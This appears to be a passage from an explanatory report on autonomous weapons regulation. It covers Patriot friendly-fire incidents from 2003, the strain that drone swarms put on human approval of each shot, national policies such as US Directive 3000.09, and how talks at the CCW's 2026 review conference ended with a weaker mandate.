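The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile destroyed it at 2.48 am local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C (FlightGlobal, 2004). The system had classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory.

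The British inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and misidentified the aircraft. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had also failed. The Register (2004) quoted Caplin as referring to the "wide classification criteria" that Patriot used to recognize anti-radiation missiles. These criteria made the target profile broad enough to fit a returning aircraft.

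FlightGlobal added that the IFF equipment had seemed to the crew to be working, and that the inquiry also named firing doctrine and training as factors. The battery was in "autonomous mode", but the magazine linked this to the battery's communications equipment. The phrase therefore probably means that the battery was working without its headquarters, not that it fired without its crew.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the Board concluded that with so many friendly aircraft in view of 60 batteries, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. The two friendly aircraft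 shot down by American batteries amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of those batteries' 11 engagements.

The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. The Board also found that the IFF system had performed poorly, as it had in exercises, and that Patriot was poorly linked to other air defences. It recommended more operator oversight and control, along with safe corridors for returning aircraft.

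Hawley traced the operators' trust in Patriot to earlier failures by the army. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the army neither fully corrected the problem in software upgrades nor taught crews about it. Training relied on rote drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held key posts. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much, since they had largely done what the army taught them.

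The published accounts do not establish that Patriot was operating as an AWS under the ICRC's definition, which depends on whether a person chose the target, but the incidents are still relevant to the ICRC's limits. A target profile for enemy missiles would satisfy the limit to military objectives by nature, but this would not protect an aircraft that also fit the profile. The victims here were allied aircrew, but an airliner that strayed into the area might have been at similar risk. Requiring approval at the press of a button would not have been enough for crews who had learned to accept the computer's classification. To supervise effectively, as the ICRC asks, operators need independent information, practice with misleading cases and permission to hold fire.

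### Swarms and learned software

A large raid leaves the operator less time for each drone. Suppose drones arrive together, leaving 100 seconds to respond, and an operator needs five seconds to check and approve each shot. One operator can then handle 20 drones. A raid of 60 would need three operators and a raid of 600 would need 30, assuming they can divide up the sky and no interceptor misses. More staff and earlier detection can therefore preserve human approval for some time, but not against every possible swarm.

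Operators might instead approve attacks on everything in a certain block of sky. If the weapon then chose the individual drones, it would still be an AWS under the ICRC's definition, and the approval would count as its activation. A cap on engagements would also be a problem, since a limit of 20 shots would leave 40 drones in a raid of 60. The crew could authorize another batch after checking the airspace again, which would preserve some human judgement without a decision on every drone.

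The duty to prefer a weapon that leaves time to intervene applies only where feasible. If every alternative would be too slow to stop a raid, the duty alone would not rule out autonomous fire, but the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons around civilians still might.

Better software could help to distinguish drones from birds and aircraft, but it may make it harder to comply with the ban on unpredictable AWS. The ICRC is relatively comfortable with existing air defences partly because their software is simple, and it considers unpredictable effects more likely with non-deterministic forms of AI. It also wants states to keep a provision in their 2026 draft that requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A trained classifier that no longer changes might prove predictable and reliable after enough realistic testing but still not be explainable. Patriot's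 failures show that an easily explained classification rule can also be wrong.

The ICRC's concern about unforeseen swarm behaviour is strongest when the swarm can change what it attacks or where it goes. It is weaker for a swarm of interceptors that uses fixed rules to divide up a list of confirmed attack drones inside closed airspace. The commander would not know which interceptor would hit which drone, but could still judge whether every possible pairing was lawful, as the ICRC asks of anyone who activates an autonomous weapon.

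## Which states accept the framework, and what has come of it?

Most states in the CCW want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's basic approach of banning some of these weapons and restricting the rest has wide support, but its specific limits have fared worse in the talks. As of early December 2026, states had not even agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### Who wants a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, tracks how many governments back binding rules. In August 2026, it counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the middle of the November conference, gives a higher count, but of states that support a binding treaty, not states ready to negotiate from that draft. Supporting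 a treaty does not mean that a state accepts everything the ICRC would put in it.

Governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama took a position close to the ICRC's, asking for a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and specific regulations. Austria wanted a protocol that would separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. South Africa also wanted a clear mandate to negotiate.

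Britain, France and Germany have been willing to work on rules without first deciding whether they will be binding. France said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate "a future instrument", but that it would accept something else if consensus required it. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the GGE's work and commanded broad support. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments.

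Several Asian states were more cautious. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatizing new technology. Japan sought rules that could gain consensus, and China sought a mandate that everyone could accept.

Russia opposed any new prohibition or restriction. The United States did not go that far in September, when it asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions, to work out how existing law applies and how states should comply with it.

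### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued in September that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for extra limits. It added that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons, but said each state should decide how.

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind anyone who uses an AWS, and a rule does not have to name a weapon to cover it. The ICRC agrees that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons, but says it "does not provide all the answers". The main reason, given in the October 2023 *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General* and the ICRC's president, is that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply. The dispute over when an attack begins is one example.

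Russia's own position supports the ICRC's, because if every state may choose its own form of control, existing law does not supply a common standard. The US delegation also said that the GGE had run out of time to agree on how IHL applies to these weapons and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it.

But states may not need a treaty to settle their disagreement about old rules. They could clarify the law in a non-binding document, which might be quicker to write and might attract governments that would never sign a treaty. However, a government could ignore the document without legal consequences. It also could not oblige anyone to follow the two rules that the ICRC most wants to add, a ban on targeting people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. Both rules would forbid some uses that a state may now consider lawful, so the dispute over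 whether existing law is clear enough is partly about whether it is strict enough.

### Where campaigners go further

Campaigners had independently proposed a similar structure. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published a week after the 2021 announcement, described the ICRC's two bans and restrictions as similar to Article 36's own approach and to the treaty elements that Stop Killer Robots had drafted. It also pointed to the same division in an opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which had judged some systems unacceptable and others in need of regulation.

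The main substantive difference between the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots is over the first ban. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee, whereas Stop Killer Robots would prohibit any autonomous weapon that people cannot use with "meaningful human control". The campaign's test is broader, because a weapon with a simple, well-understood target profile might be predictable and still search for enemy radars for a month with nobody able to recall it. The ICRC would deal with that weapon through its limits on duration and its rules on supervision and self-destruction. The two groups' wording has since become more similar. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement during the November conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

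Campaigners have also been quicker to consider leaving the CCW. Article 36 argued in 2021 that if that year's review conference did not move straight to negotiations, states should start them independently. As evidence of urgency, it quoted a UN panel of experts on Libya, which had reported that in March 2020 drones or autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, hunted down retreating fighters. The panel described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Because the panel wrote "or", the passage does not establish which kind of weapon made any particular strike, or whether an autonomous weapon selected a human target.

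### How national policies treat defensive weapons

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive waives this senior review for some defensive weapons. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select and engage only materiel targets, meaning objects. It must also do one of the following:

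- protect a crewed installation from a fixed position, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft from on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks, which leave little time to respond or send more weapons than the defenders could handle one by one;
- defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels that the armed forces have deployed on operations.

A frigate's CIWS and a tank's active protection system both qualify for the exemption as on-board defences of crewed platforms. Most of the exemption's conditions resemble the ICRC's, but the US directive does not limit these weapons to military objectives by nature or to places without civilians. The exemption removes only a layer of Pentagon approval, so IHL and the general requirement of human judgement still apply. A network of guns and interceptor drones that protects a whole city would probably not qualify, since a city is not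 an installation in the usual sense. US policy would still allow such a network if senior officials approved it.

The directive has no counterpart to the ICRC's ban on targeting people. An anti-personnel AWS would need senior approval, and officials could grant it.

China has proposed a much narrower ban. Its 2022 working paper for the GGE listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it operates without human control throughout its task. The natural reading seems to be that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. The ban would then exempt practically all missile defences in service, because their crews can switch them off. An army could also escape the ban with a weapon that targets soldiers by giving its operators a way to stop it. The ICRC's approach is harder to evade in this way because it depends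 on what the weapon targets and where it operates.

### From the 2023 appeal to the 2026 report

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked states to negotiate a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons and to finish it by 2026, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The appeal set a deadline and put the UN's most senior official behind the ICRC's position, but it gave no one the power to start negotiations.

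The UN General Assembly then took up the issue. According to the ICRC, Austria and 43 co-sponsors put forward its first resolution on AWS in 2023, and 164 states supported it. A 2025 resolution called on CCW members to complete the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiations". In a further vote in October 2026, 163 states were reportedly in favour. These majorities are larger than any count of states that want a binding treaty, partly because voting for more work on a text commits a government to less. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and these left the decision to the CCW, where any member can block it.

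The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report contained:

- a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement of how IHL applies, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement of control and human judgement;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects;
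- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The report therefore keeps much of the reasoning behind the ICRC's first ban. France also saw in it the twofold approach of prohibitions and regulations. But the draft that the ICRC examined in August did not ban targeting people or limit targets to military objectives by nature, and the final version probably doesn't either. Most of the late changes that delegates described removed content. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes in the last week. Panama regretted that the report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement and control. The ICRC had specifically asked states in August to keep the detail of that guidance.

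France named other gaps, including the lack of limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. This gap directly affects the ICRC's framework, because a commander who confines a weapon to one sector for ten minutes achieves little if its software can extend the sector or the time.

Even where delegates agreed on wording, they disagreed about how much they had achieved. The United States praised the characterization of autonomous weapons, which it said had long eluded the group. Italy called it broad enough to refine in later negotiations, which means that states have postponed some arguments about what it covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)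 concluded that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### How the November conference lost the word "negotiate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in August and called the conference "the clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. A more popular proposal gave negotiators until 2028.

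Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament diplomacy and favours a treaty, followed the successive drafts. The table is based on his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
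| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2.00 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

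Supporters of a treaty had therefore stopped insisting that it be legally binding before they dropped the word "negotiate". They hoped to win over Russia and the United States, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates told one another in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the other members had to choose between a weaker mandate and none.

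Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and says both whittled down the text during the week. But the objections reported in the last hours were Russian, so there is less evidence about the American role at that stage.

A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal led by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But that mandate called for a convention, whereas the CCW's calls only for "an instrument". The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" also matters, because those words described the structure the ICRC had sought since 2021. States can still include bans under the new wording, but a state that opposes them no longer has to argue against the mandate.

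The conference's president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, was more hopeful. He said in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, that the work should take place over the next two years. He expected it to establish which weapons IHL can forbid and which ones states can regulate. If he is right, the ICRC's division between banned and regulated weapons may return, though any one of the CCW's 128 members could still block it.

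### After the conference

The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. On 24 November, Spoljaric raised the subject in a speech to the UN Security Council. In the title of the published speech, the ICRC (2026) said that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere, and Løvold reached the same conclusion. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW, is a precedent. A separate treaty could contain both of the ICRC's bans without Russian consent, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

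Not all supporters of a treaty want to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa, which asked for a mandate to negotiate, warned in September that a second forum would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also wanted to keep the work in the CCW, where the major military powers take part.

Panama has suggested exploring a route within the CCW, citing a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Under Article 8, a majority of the CCW's members can call a conference on a proposed new protocol, provided the majority includes at least 18 states. Russia could not stop such a conference from opening, but it could stop the conference from adopting anything if the CCW's usual practice of consensus were followed.
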